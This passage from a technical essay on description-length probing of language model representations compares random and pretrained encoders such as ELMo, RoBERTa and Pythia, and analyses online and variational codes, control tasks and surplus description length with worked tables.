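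The two methods give very different model costs when the labels are independent and random. The online codelength is then about n log₂ K, because earlier labels don't help to predict later ones. Voita and Titov subtract the training loss, which is near zero for a probe that has memorised the labels, so their model cost is about n log₂ K. Donoway and colleagues subtract the test loss, which stays at log₂ K per label, so their model cost is about zero. Their version therefore counts only what the probe learned that carries over to new data, while Voita and Titov's also counts what it memorised. The choice of version could affect how the codelength is split between model and data for a random encoder, if its probe relies more on memorisation, but the total is the same in both.

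### Choices that change the codelength

The online codelength depends on the labels, the representations and the training procedure. A probe that learns badly from 1,000 examples will give a long code even if a better training procedure would have given a short one.

The total depends on the order of the labels, because the early labels determine what the first probes learn. Donoway and colleagues point out that random shuffling adds variance without changing the expected value. They recommend using the same order for every model in a comparison or averaging over several orders.

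Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use the second approach in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They tested methods that score how much each word in a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. Their probe took the highest of these scores as input, rather than an encoder's representations, and predicted whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They first trained the probe on 10 per cent of the data, then updated it after every 10 examples. They repeated this on 10 random reshufflings of the data and reported the average number of bits per label.

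Updating the same probe throughout takes less compute than training a new one for each block. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) studies this approach for neural networks in general and mixes earlier examples back into the training data as training continues. Because continual updating is a different learning procedure, its codelengths should not be compared directly with those from Voita and Titov's method.

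In the invented example, removing the block boundary at label 200 would raise the totals to 500 and 920 bits and lower compression to 4.0 and 2.2. The probes trained on only 100 labels would then also have to encode labels 201 to 400, at 0.6 and 1.8 bits per label.

The first block also sets an upper limit on compression. If it contains 10 per cent of the labels, the codelength is at least 10 per cent of the uniform codelength, so compression can't exceed 10 even if the probe predicts every later label perfectly. With Voita and Titov's first block of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 1,000.

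Some studies use compression to compare datasets of different sizes, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does for languages with different sets of speech sounds. But dividing by the uniform codelength does not remove the effect of dataset size. Encoder A's compression rises from 2.4 after 400 labels to 4.3 after 1,000 because the later labels take fewer bits to encode.

With few labels, a large network can quickly overfit and make confident mistakes on the next block. Blier and Ollivier saw this with a 13-layer network on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total codelength stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000 because its early losses were so high. Statisticians call this delay the catch-up phenomenon.

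Blier and Ollivier fixed most of this problem by choosing the best stopping point for each block from up to ten passes through the training data. Alice can tell Bob which stopping point she chose in about 3 bits per block. This reduced the codelength from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits without changing the architecture. *Rissanen Data Analysis* extends the idea to choosing the best of M kinds of model for each block, using log₂ M bits per block to identify it.

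Voita and Titov decide when to stop training the probe by checking its loss on a development set, which has 40,117 labelled words in the control-task experiment. Bob would need these labels to stop at the same point, but the codelength formula does not include them. Sending them at the uniform rate would take about 220 kilobits, more than twice the 96 kilobits that Voita and Titov report for real tags on ELMo's first layer.

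This omission should not favour one encoder over another, because both use the same development labels. But it makes codelength harder to interpret as a measure of learning from few labels. The first probe trains on about 950 words, but more than forty times as many development words are used to help decide when to stop training. Its loss is therefore probably lower than it would be if only 950 labelled words were available.

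An overconfident probe produces a longer code than a well-calibrated probe with the same accuracy. Suppose two probes predict the same labels on a four-class task and are right 90 per cent of the time. The first always assigns its predicted label a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other classes, so it needs 0.63 bits per label on average. The second assigns its predicted label 0.999 and splits the rest the same way. It needs 1.16 bits per label because each mistake takes about 11.6 bits instead of 4.9.

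*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* reduces this problem with forward-calibration, which adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right. Without such a correction, a random encoder's codelength could be longer partly because its probe was more overconfident, and not only because the labels were harder to predict from its representations.

Voita and Titov tried ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. On ELMo's first layer, the online codelength ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags and from 477 to 790 for the control task. They conclude that description length makes it unnecessary to search for probe settings. This holds for ranking the two tasks, since the control task always had the longer code, but its code was between 5.4 and 8.8 times as long, depending on the probe.

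### Do the two codes agree?

Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code compressed labels much less than the online code did. For each method, they report the shortest codelength among the networks they tried. They give their variational result for MNIST as both 22.2 and 24.1 kilobits.

| Dataset | Uniform code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
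| MNIST | 199 | 22.2 or 24.1 | 4.10 |
| CIFAR10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

The result was surprising because variational training directly minimises the codelength and ordinary training does not. Theory also gave no obvious reason to expect such a large gap. Under strong assumptions, Bayesian and online codelengths become nearly equal as the dataset grows, though neural networks generally don't meet those assumptions.

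Blier and Ollivier suggest several causes. The optimiser may not have found the best β, or their bell-shaped distributions may have been too simple to describe the suitable weights. Even a perfect Bayesian code might be longer than the online one. They consider the prior an unlikely cause, since changing its width made little difference.

Voita and Titov's two codes gave similar results. For real part-of-speech tags on ELMo's first layer, the variational code took 85 kilobits and the online code took 96. Voita and Titov call the agreement surprising and speculate that Blier and Ollivier's results may be due to the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used.

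That explanation is plausible, because the pruning method uses a different kind of prior and can remove neurons that would otherwise add bits to the description length. But Voita and Titov did not test it by running Blier and Ollivier's method on their probes or the pruning method on images. The tasks also differ, since Blier and Ollivier's networks had to learn to classify images from pixels, whereas a probe starts from representations that may already make the labels easy to predict.

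Voita and Titov also take the agreement between the two codes as evidence that learning from few examples and succeeding with a small probe reflect the same property, which they call the strength of the regularity in the data. If the codes ranked encoders differently, researchers would have to decide which of the two abilities mattered for their question.

The online code is easier to use because it works with a standard probe and training procedure. The variational code needs special layers and a different loss function, but it also produces the pruned probe. Sun and colleagues chose the online code and warn that variational codelengths depend strongly on the prior and on the family of distributions for β. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also use the online code.

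## How many more bits does a random encoder need?

On seven labelling tasks, Voita and Titov needed between 1.3 and 1.9 times as many bits to encode the labels from a random ELMo as from the pretrained one. The probes' error rates differ by similar ratios, so codelength adds less information beyond accuracy here than the raw figures suggest. It adds much more when the comparison is between real labels and the random labels of control tasks.

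### Seven tasks on ELMo

The random encoder is the partly random ELMo, which keeps the trained embeddings. In every task, the probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder.

Part-of-speech tagging is one of three tasks that label a single span of text. The others are constituent labelling, which gives the type of a phrase (such as noun phrase), and entity labelling, which gives the type of a name (such as location for "Wind Cave"). The remaining four tasks label pairs of spans. Dependency labelling gives the grammatical relation between two words, and semantic role labelling gives the role a phrase plays in a verb's action. Coreference labelling records whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Relation classification assigns one of 19 labels to the connection between two nouns,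 such as a shaman and the herbs he uses.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and online codelength in kilobits for the first layer above the embeddings. The preprint and the published paper have the same figures. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, are the random encoder's codelength and error rate divided by the pretrained encoder's.

| Task | Training labels | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, pretrained | Kilobits, random | Codelength ratio | Error ratio |
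|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2,070,382 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Constituents | 1,851,590 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Dependencies | 203,919 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Entities | 128,738 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles | 598,983 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Coreference | 207,830 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
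| Relations | 6,851 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The number of extra bits per label is small on some tasks and considerable on others: 0.05 per word for parts of speech, 0.28 per phrase for constituents and 0.45 per pair for relations. The compression figures in the paper imply a kilobit of 1,024 bits. The ratios also depend on the number of labels, so they are only roughly comparable between tasks.

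### What codelength adds to the error rate

Voita and Titov argue that probe accuracy does not substantially favour pretrained encoders over random ones, whereas codelength shows a large difference. For parts of speech, the two accuracies do look much closer than the two codelengths, but this is mostly because accuracy counts correct answers instead of mistakes. The ratio between the error rates is larger than the ratio between the codelengths.

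The codelength ratio averages 1.5 over the seven tasks, and the error ratio averages 1.6. The error ratio is clearly higher on parts of speech, dependencies and semantic roles, while the codelength ratio is clearly higher only on constituents. The pretrained encoder does better on every task by both measures. A researcher could have learned from the accuracies alone which encoder was better and by roughly what factor.

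Codelength could still add information about how quickly the probe learns, because it includes the losses from small training sets. Comparing the random layer with the embeddings beneath it gives some sign of this. On all seven tasks, the random layer reduces the error rate by a larger percentage than it reduces the online codelength. It cuts errors by 17 per cent and codelength by only 4 per cent for semantic roles, and errors by 51 per cent and codelength by 36 per cent for parts of speech.

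In coreference, the extreme case, the probe is more accurate on the random layer than on the embeddings (90.7 against 89.9 per cent), but the online code is longer (65 kilobits against 60). The random layer's mixture of surrounding words helps the probe slightly when it has all the labels, but adds more bits than it saves over the whole transmission.

Slow learning from random vectors would produce this pattern, and Zhang and Bowman's first random layer also fell behind its embeddings on part-of-speech tagging when labels were scarce. Overconfident mistakes could also produce the pattern, because they lengthen the code without changing accuracy. The losses on each block would help distinguish these explanations, but Voita and Titov plot learning curves only for the control-task experiment.

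### How much does context help the random encoder?

Voita and Titov prefer to compare each encoder with the embeddings, which both encoders share. They report that on all tasks the random encoder's compression is closer to the embeddings' than to the pretrained encoder's. They conclude from this that the random encoder gains at most half as much from context as the pretrained one.

For parts of speech, compression is 24.5 with the embeddings, 58.8 with the pretrained first layer and 38.5 with the random first layer. The pretrained layer gains 34.3 over the embeddings and the random layer gains 14.0, or 41 per cent as much, which agrees with the claim. Measured in bits, though, the pretrained layer saves 270 kilobits relative to the embeddings and the random layer saves 168, or 62 per cent as much.

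The next table repeats this calculation for every task, again with the online code and the first layer.

| Task | Embeddings, kilobits | Saved by pretrained layer | Saved by random layer | Random share of bits saved | Random share of compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 270 | 168 | 62% | 41% |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 579 | 68 | 12% | 6% |
| Dependencies | 175 | 101 | 69 | 68% | 47% |
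| Entities | 40 | 13 | 5 | 38% | 30% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 169 | 16 | 9% | 5% |
| Coreference | 60 | 9 | −5 | negative | negative |
| Relations | 15.9 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 58% | 43% |

In compression, the claim holds on all seven tasks. In bits saved, it fails on parts of speech, dependencies and relations.

The two shares differ because compression has the codelength in its denominator, so saving a given number of bits raises compression more when the code is already short. Going from 462 to 294 kilobits saves 168 kilobits and adds 14.0 to compression, while going from 294 to 192 saves only 102 kilobits but adds 20.3. The random encoder's share of the compression gain equals its share of the bits saved multiplied by the pretrained codelength and divided by the random one, so its share is smaller in compression than in bits whenever its code is longer.

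Bits seem the better unit for this question because they can be added, and the question is how much context shortens the message. Even when measured by compression, the claim depends on the layer and the code. The random encoder gets 4.2 of the pretrained encoder's gain of 7.3 on dependencies with the second layer and the online code, and 18.0 of 30.6 on parts of speech with the first layer and the variational code.

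The differences between tasks are larger than any of these disagreements. Random context provides most of the saving on dependencies and almost none on constituents or semantic roles. One possible reason, which Voita and Titov do not test, is that a random network passes on the words and their neighbours, which often determine the grammatical relation between two words, while the type of a long phrase depends on how its words combine.

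### The two codes disagree about the random encoder

The agreement Voita and Titov report between the online and variational codes comes from the control-task experiment. In the random-encoder experiment, the two codes agree well for the pretrained encoder, differing by at most about 10 per cent on the first layer. For the random encoder, the online code is longer than the variational code on all seven tasks, by up to 23 per cent.

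The gap between the encoders is therefore smaller under the variational code. The codelength ratio runs from 1.1 on coreference to 1.5 on constituents, and it is below the online ratio on every task.

The measured benefit of the random layer depends on the code. On constituents, the layer saves 68 kilobits relative to the embeddings under the online code and 304 under the variational code. On semantic roles, it saves 16 and 105, respectively. An experimenter would conclude from the online code that random context is nearly useless for these tasks, but from the variational code that it provides more than half the benefit of pretrained context.

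Part of the explanation seems to be that ordinary training left information in the random vectors unused. On the random layer, the ordinary probe labels 77.6 per cent of constituents correctly and the variational probe 81.4 per cent. For semantic roles, the figures are 84.4 and 86.6 per cent. On the pretrained layer, the ordinary probe is slightly ahead on both tasks. The ordinary probe used dropout, which switches off some of its units at random during training, and stopped training early. The variational probe had no dropout and trained for longer. A different training procedure might therefore have shortened the random encoder's online code.

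This cannot be the whole explanation. For relations on the random layer, the variational probe still has the shorter code, even though it is much less accurate than the ordinary probe (60.7 against 69.1 per cent).

Coreference again gives the most awkward result. The variational code is shorter for the second random layer (54.3 kilobits) than for the second pretrained layer (56.8). The variational probe is also marginally more accurate on the random layer, at 90.45 against 90.29 per cent. With the ordinary probe, the pretrained layer has both higher accuracy and a shorter codelength. The variational codelengths differ by less than 5 per cent, without repeated runs, so they are weak evidence that random weights are better, but they do show that codelength does not always rank the pretrained encoder first.

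### Are the extra bits in the probe or in the labels?

A code can be longer because the probe is more complicated or because it predicts the labels less well. For control tasks, much of the extra length comes from the probe's complexity. After pruning, the probe kept several times as many hidden units for random tags as for real ones.

Nothing comparable happens with random encoders. For parts of speech, the pruned probe keeps 42 and 172 units in its two inner layers with the pretrained encoder, and 50 and 228 with the random one. For constituents, it keeps 53 and 227 units with the pretrained encoder, and 57 and 235 with the random one. For relations, the random encoder's probe is slightly smaller. The number of units is only a rough guide to how many bits it takes to send the probe, since that also depends on how precisely each weight has to be sent, but these counts give no reason to think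 that random encoders need much larger probes.

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, split the online code for RoBERTa into these two parts. They compared three fully random copies with 13 versions pretrained on 1 million to 30 billion words, using ten tasks that include several of those above. On most tasks, the model part of the code was smallest for the random encoders. Their explanation is that the probe could extract hardly anything from the random vectors, even with the full training set, so it learned little that needed encoding.

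When the total is longer but the model part is shorter, the data part (the final probe's log loss) must account for more than the whole difference. So for a fully random RoBERTa, the extra bits come mostly from worse predictions at the end of training, which would also show up in an ordinary log loss. ELMo's random layers may behave differently, because they sit on top of trained embeddings and allow the probe to do well on many tasks.

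This result also makes it harder to interpret the model part as the effort needed to extract a property, because a small model part can mean either that the property is easy to extract or that the probe extracted almost none of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the model part started to fall on many tasks once the encoder had enough pretraining data. That would fit with properties becoming easier to extract, but the trend was too inconsistent for them to draw a conclusion.

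### Why both random layers cost the same

The random encoder's first and second layers have almost identical codelengths. Under the online code, both take 294 kilobits for parts of speech, and on every other task they differ by less than 1 per cent. The pretrained layers differ more. For parts of speech, the code grows from 192 kilobits at the first layer to 216 at the second.

Voita and Titov attribute this to the lack of a training objective. They say the objective determines how a network's representations change from layer to layer, so without training there is no such change. They also say the second pretrained layer is worse than the first on all tasks, though under the online code it is slightly better on entities and relations.

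The choice of random weights probably matters too. ELMo's random layers use orthonormal matrices, which preserve the distances between vectors. A second such layer keeps much of the same information but rearranges it, and there is no reason to expect a newly initialised probe to learn more easily from one arrangement than the other. The two layers are not exactly equivalent, because an LSTM also applies non-linear functions and mixes in more context.

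The second layer of Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM gave clearly lower part-of-speech accuracy than the first when labels were scarce. An untrained network can therefore lose usable information between layers, so the layers of a random encoder may not have equal codelengths.

### Control tasks give a clearer separation

In the control-task experiment, Voita and Titov kept the pretrained ELMo and replaced the part-of-speech tags with random ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent and online codelength in kilobits. The data and the version of ELMo differ from those in the random-encoder experiment, so the totals can't be compared with the earlier ones.

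| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the code for the random tags is 1.7 times as long. Accuracy and codelength therefore rank the two sets of tags in opposite orders, which never happens with the pretrained and random encoders in the first table. The paper describes the codes for random tags as at least twice as long, but this is true only of the upper layers.

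The probe can reach a higher accuracy on random tags than on real ones because the embedding identifies the word, which is enough to determine a random tag but not always a real one. The higher score is therefore not an error, though Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong in this case. To reach that score, the probe has to learn an unrelated tag for each word, whereas real tags follow patterns that many words share, and accuracy doesn't measure this difference.

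On the upper layers, the random tags take 5.4 and 6.2 times as many bits as the real ones. Voita and Titov expected the code for the random tags to grow with each layer, because that task measures how well a probe can memorise word identity. The random encoder never needs more than 1.9 times as many bits as the trained one. Random tags remove the patterns a probe could generalise from, while replacing ELMo's upper weights leaves the real labels, the trained embeddings and a scrambled version of the context.

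### Stability across probes and seeds

Codelength was more stable than accuracy in the control-task experiment. On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of Voita and Titov's ten probe settings and for the real tags in the other two. The code for the random tags was always 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as the code for the real tags.

They also repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 97.31 on its second. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses their order. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart.

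Neither check covers the random encoders. The comparison with random encoders uses one probe architecture for each code, and Voita and Titov report no repeated seeds and no second set of random weights. In later work, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the stability of codelength as their reason for using one group of probe settings on all their encoders, including the random ones.

The stability may not carry over to random encoders. Across the ten settings, the online code for real tags on ELMo's first layer varied by only about 10 per cent, but the longer code for random tags varied by 66 per cent. A change of that size in a random encoder's code could erase most of the ratios in the first table, or double the excess. The disagreement between the ordinary and variational probes on constituents also suggests that random encoders are sensitive to how the probe is trained. The order of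 the encoders probably holds on most tasks, because the pretrained layer gives the shorter description under both codes, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### Codelength during pretraining

A random encoder is also the starting point of pretraining, so researchers can follow codelength from the random weights to the finished model. Müller-Eberstein et al. (2023) did this for BERT in *Subspace Chronicles*, using five random initialisations and 58 checkpoints for each. They trained linear variational probes on a weighted average of all the layers for nine tasks, and expressed each codelength as a percentage of the codelength at step 0.

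Before any pretraining, the probes already scored above 60 per cent macro-F1 on parts of speech and coreference. Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses and counts every class equally. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the probes were memorising the random but fixed embeddings. F1 and codelength then improved steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, within the first 0.5 per cent of pretraining.

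After that, F1 on parts of speech levelled off but the codelength kept falling, so codelength detected a change that F1 missed. The same was largely true of coreference, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where F1 rose little over the whole of pretraining while the codes became shorter.

It is less clear how much that change matters. The question-answering probes' accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing for most of pretraining. The codelength can fall without the answers improving if the probe gives the right label slightly more probability, or if a simpler probe does equally well. Dividing by the codelength at step 0 also hides how good the random encoder was, because every task starts at 100 per cent whether the probe could already solve much of it or none.

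van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same method to Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next word. They covered five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each with ten seeds, and seven of the nine tasks. The codelength ratio began to improve at around 1,000 steps and settled at around 10,000, and macro-F1 followed the same timing. On syntactic tasks, all sizes ended with similar ratios. On semantic ones, such as entities and sentiment, the models with more than 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower.

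van der Wal and colleagues find it remarkable that these phases occur at the same time as in BERT. That is true in training steps but not in text. Each Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so 10,000 steps come to about 21 billion tokens, against the 133 million that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count for BERT. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of text here, but the two model families differ in too many other ways to tell.

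Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the pretraining corpus instead of the length of training. Most of the fall in codelength came with the first 100 million words, and on syntactic tasks it came sooner. Nearly all the improvement in the F1 scores of ordinary probes also came by 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues also trained the whole network on harder language-understanding tasks, where performance improved fastest beyond a billion words.

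Measuring probe scores at step 0 can also reveal a strong random baseline, without any codelength. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for Pythia. On three groups of number tasks, the probe scored between 0.86 and 0.89 before pretraining, probably because it had learned a value for each number and the same numbers appeared in the test data. The paper therefore does not treat high scores later in pretraining as evidence that the model encodes how the numbers compare.

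## Does the verdict depend on how much data is used?

Description length can rank two representations one way on a few hundred labels and the opposite way on several hundred thousand. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found such a reversal between layers of ELMo and proposed two measures that do not depend on dataset size. They did not test a random encoder, but their reasoning implies that, on a large enough dataset, the ratio between the codelengths of a random and a pretrained encoder reflects only how well the two probes eventually predict, regardless of how fast each one learned.

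### Where two curves cross

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* compares measures using the loss-data curve, written here as L(n), which gives the loss of a probe trained on n examples. Validation loss is the value of the curve at one n, and description length is the sum of its values from 0 to n, so both require a choice of n. In practice, n is usually just the amount of labelled data available.

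If one representation's loss curve lies below the other's at every dataset size, the choice of n doesn't affect which one ranks better. If the curves cross, the rankings by validation loss and by description length can both reverse as n grows. The ranking by description length reverses later, because description length is the area under the curve up to n, which still includes the losses from before the crossing.

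Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label is 1 if a fixed, unknown subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. They compare two representations of the input, the raw string and a single bit that is the correct label flipped with probability α.

A probe on the noisy label can do no better than copy it, so its accuracy is 1 − α however many examples it has. A learner on the raw bits starts by guessing, but each labelled example gives it an equation about which positions matter. Once it has d independent equations, it can solve them by Gaussian elimination and predict every later label correctly.

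Suppose that d is 20 and α is 0.1. Encoding the labels from the noisy label then takes about 0.47 bits per example at every n. Encoding them from the raw string takes one bit for each example that adds an independent equation and nothing for the others, so the total never exceeds 20 bits. The raw string gives higher accuracy after about 22 examples, but a shorter description length only after about 43. With 30 examples, the raw string allows almost perfect prediction but has the longer description length, at 20 bits against 14 for the noisy label. With 1,000 examples, its description length is still 20 bits, while the noisy label's is 469.

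Unlike a neural probe, this learner solves equations, and Whitney and colleagues call the example concocted. Their experiments test whether the same thing happens with real representations.

### Reversals on real data

For the larger experiment, they used Voita and Titov's code and probe to tag parts of speech from ELMo's embeddings and its two upper layers. They averaged the results over four random seeds, each with a different sample of the data. The table gives the results in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

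| Training words | Measure | Embeddings | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Validation loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Validation loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 words, the embeddings have the shortest code, 12 per cent shorter than the first layer's, but with 474,838 words they have the longest, 1.76 times the first layer's. Voita and Titov used about twice as many words, and their figures give a ratio of 1.80, so the order seems settled by 474,838 words.

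Whitney and colleagues say that the best representation by validation loss also changes with the size of the dataset. This is only partly true for these layers, because the first layer has the lowest loss at both sizes, though by a negligible 0.01 at the smaller one, and only the embeddings and the second layer swap ranks.

The totals in the two papers are hard to reconcile. Voita and Titov encode the second half of their data with a probe trained on the first half, so the losses in the table imply totals of about 173,000 nats for the embeddings, 91,000 for the first layer and 108,000 for the second. They report 173, 96 and 115 kilobits, which are almost the same numbers even though a bit is smaller than a nat. The unit may be mislabelled in one of the papers. That would not affect comparisons between layers within each paper.

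The smaller experiment compared three representations of the handwritten digits in MNIST: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and an eight-number summary from an autoencoder trained on MNIST. With 60 images, the autoencoder's summary had the shortest description length, at 94 nats against 123 for the CIFAR network and 147 for the pixels. With 31,936 images, the CIFAR network had the shortest, at 2,165 nats against 4,898 for the summary and 5,002 for the pixels.

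By then the pixels had a lower loss than the summary (0.10 against 0.13), but their code was still longer because their loss had been higher earlier. At those losses, the two codes would be equal in length after roughly 3,500 more images.

### Fixing the loss instead of the data

Whitney and colleagues' two measures fix a loss, ε, that counts as solving the task, and then measure what it takes to get there. Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest training set that suffices:

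εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

Surplus description length adds up the loss above ε at every training size:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where i runs from 1 to infinity. On the graph, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε. They first define it with the conditional entropy of the labels in place of ε. This is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because the same input can have different labels. Since nobody knows its value for real data, they replace it with a chosen threshold.

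If the loss never rises as the training set grows, the sum stops growing at the first size where L(n) reaches ε, so more data cannot change it. If the loss is still above ε when the data run out, the result is only a lower bound, reported with a "greater than" sign. The measure then does not rank the representations, whereas description length always does.

The invented encoders from the description-length example show both outcomes. Encoder A's probe had a loss of 0.6 bits per label after training on 100 labels, 0.4 after 200 and 0.2 after 400. Encoder B's probe had losses of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.3 at the same sizes. With ε at 0.5 bits, A needs 200 labels and has a surplus of 160 bits, while B needs 400 labels and has a surplus of 460 bits. With ε at 0.25 bits, A needs 400 labels and has a surplus of 240 bits. B doesn't reach this threshold at any size tested, so it needs more than 400 labels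 and has a surplus of more than 590 bits.

For the ELMo layers, Whitney and colleagues set the loss threshold ε to 0.1 nats. With 461 words, every result was a lower bound. With the larger dataset, the first layer reached the threshold at about 238,000 words and the second at about 475,000, while the embeddings needed more words than were available. These are the smallest tested sizes at which the loss was low enough, so somewhat fewer words may be sufficient.

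The surplus figures for ELMo are less reliable. As long as the loss stays above ε, the surplus should equal the description length minus ε times n. The lower bounds for MNIST fit this formula exactly. For ELMo at 461 words, the description length and the surplus should differ by 46 nats, but they differ by between 406 and 481, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same curve. Both sets put the layers in the same order.

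The surplus can separate representations more sharply than the description length. With the larger MNIST dataset, the description length for the pixels is 2.3 times that for the CIFAR network, but the surplus is 7 times as large (1,837 nats against 261). Both description lengths include up to 0.1 nats per image, however well the probe has learned the task. The surplus excludes this amount, so it mostly measures the loss incurred while the probe is still learning.

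### What a larger dataset does to the random encoder's ratio

None of these representations came from a random encoder. Even ELMo's embeddings are pretrained, and the raw pixels are the closest to an untrained baseline. But the constant code length per label that brings the MNIST description lengths closer together would do the same for those of a pretrained encoder and its random copy.

Suppose that a probe's loss approaches a limit, L∞, as its training set grows. The codelength for n labels is then

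codelength(n) = n L∞ + R(n),

where R(n) is the learning cost, the sum of the amounts by which the loss exceeded its limit at each earlier size. Because those amounts shrink towards zero, R(n) grows more slowly than n, and the codelength per label approaches L∞.

In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) state that, for well-behaved statistical models, the extra code length due to learning grows in proportion to log n, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of bits to it. They caution that neural networks violate the assumptions behind this result, but the argument here requires only that the loss converges.

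If the limiting losses are above zero, the ratio of the random encoder's codelength to the pretrained encoder's therefore approaches the ratio of their limiting losses, which is 1 if those losses are equal. In the invented example below, the pretrained encoder has a limiting loss of 0.1 bits and a learning cost of 1,000 bits. The random encoder has a limiting loss of either 0.1 or 0.15 bits and a learning cost of 10,000 bits. For simplicity, both probes have finished learning by 10,000 labels.

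| Labels | Pretrained, bits | Random with limit 0.1, bits | Ratio | Random with limit 0.15, bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 5.5 | 11,500 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 | 1.8 | 25,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 110,000 | 1.1 | 160,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,010,000 | 1.0 | 1,510,000 | 1.5 |

In every row, the random encoder uses ten times as many bits for learning as the pretrained one, but at 10 million labels the ratio of their description lengths barely reflects this. The difference between the description lengths still does if both encoders approach the same final loss, because it stays at 9,000 bits. If their final losses differ, the difference grows with the dataset and eventually reflects only those losses.

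Surplus description length distinguishes the two cases. With ε at 0.1 bits and equal limits, the surpluses are 1,000 and 10,000 bits at every size in the table. If the random encoder's loss never falls below 0.15, its surplus is unbounded, and an experimenter would see a lower bound that rises with dataset size.

The codelength ratio starts at about 1, just as the accuracy gap starts small, so if the limits are equal, the ratio must rise before it falls. It can also fall below 1 if pretraining discarded information that the labels depend on, as happens with the noisy label in the parity task.

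Voita and Titov's ratio of 1.5 for parts of speech comes from a single dataset size, about 2.07 million words. It could mostly reflect slower learning with the random encoder, which would matter less with more data, or a lasting difference in loss. The probe's accuracy was still 2.1 points lower with the random encoder at that size, which suggests that at least some of the difference would persist with much more data. The losses on the last few blocks of each code would help distinguish the two explanations.

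Their first block, 0.1 per cent of the data, also moves the ratio towards 1, because it takes the same number of bits with any encoder. With 48 tags, it adds about 0.0056 bits per label to both averages, or about 11 kilobits to each of the totals they report, 192 and 294 kilobits. This addition grows in proportion to the dataset, so the ratio would approach 1 with more data even if both limiting losses were zero.

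### Who chooses the threshold?

The choice of the loss threshold ε can reverse a ranking, as the choice of n can. On MNIST with 60 images, the autoencoder's summary reached a loss of 0.70 nats, compared with 0.88 for the CIFAR network and 1.54 for the pixels. The summary would therefore need the fewest examples if ε were about 0.7, but it was the only one of the three that never reached an ε of 0.1.

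Whitney and colleagues suggest training a model on a large amount of raw data and setting ε to that model's loss plus a small allowance for estimation error. Any representation at least as good as the raw input can then achieve the task. For research, they recommend benchmarks that fix the dataset, ε and the probe in advance. For a practical system, they would take ε from the design requirements, such as 80 per cent accuracy on each video frame for an object detector.

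These are reasonable conventions, and a stated threshold is easier to criticise than a dataset size that nobody chose deliberately. But the comparison between a pretrained and a random encoder is especially sensitive to the threshold. The random encoder needs a very large but finite number of labels if ε is slightly above its limiting loss, and no number is enough if ε is slightly below it. By choosing ε, an experimenter could make the ratio between the numbers of labels the two encoders need almost as large as they liked.

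Epsilon sample complexity can also use accuracy as its criterion. The earlier estimates of how many more labels Zhang and Bowman's random encoder needs are comparisons of this kind, and they vary with the target accuracy. Reporting results at a range of thresholds, or the whole curve, would be more informative than reporting a single factor.

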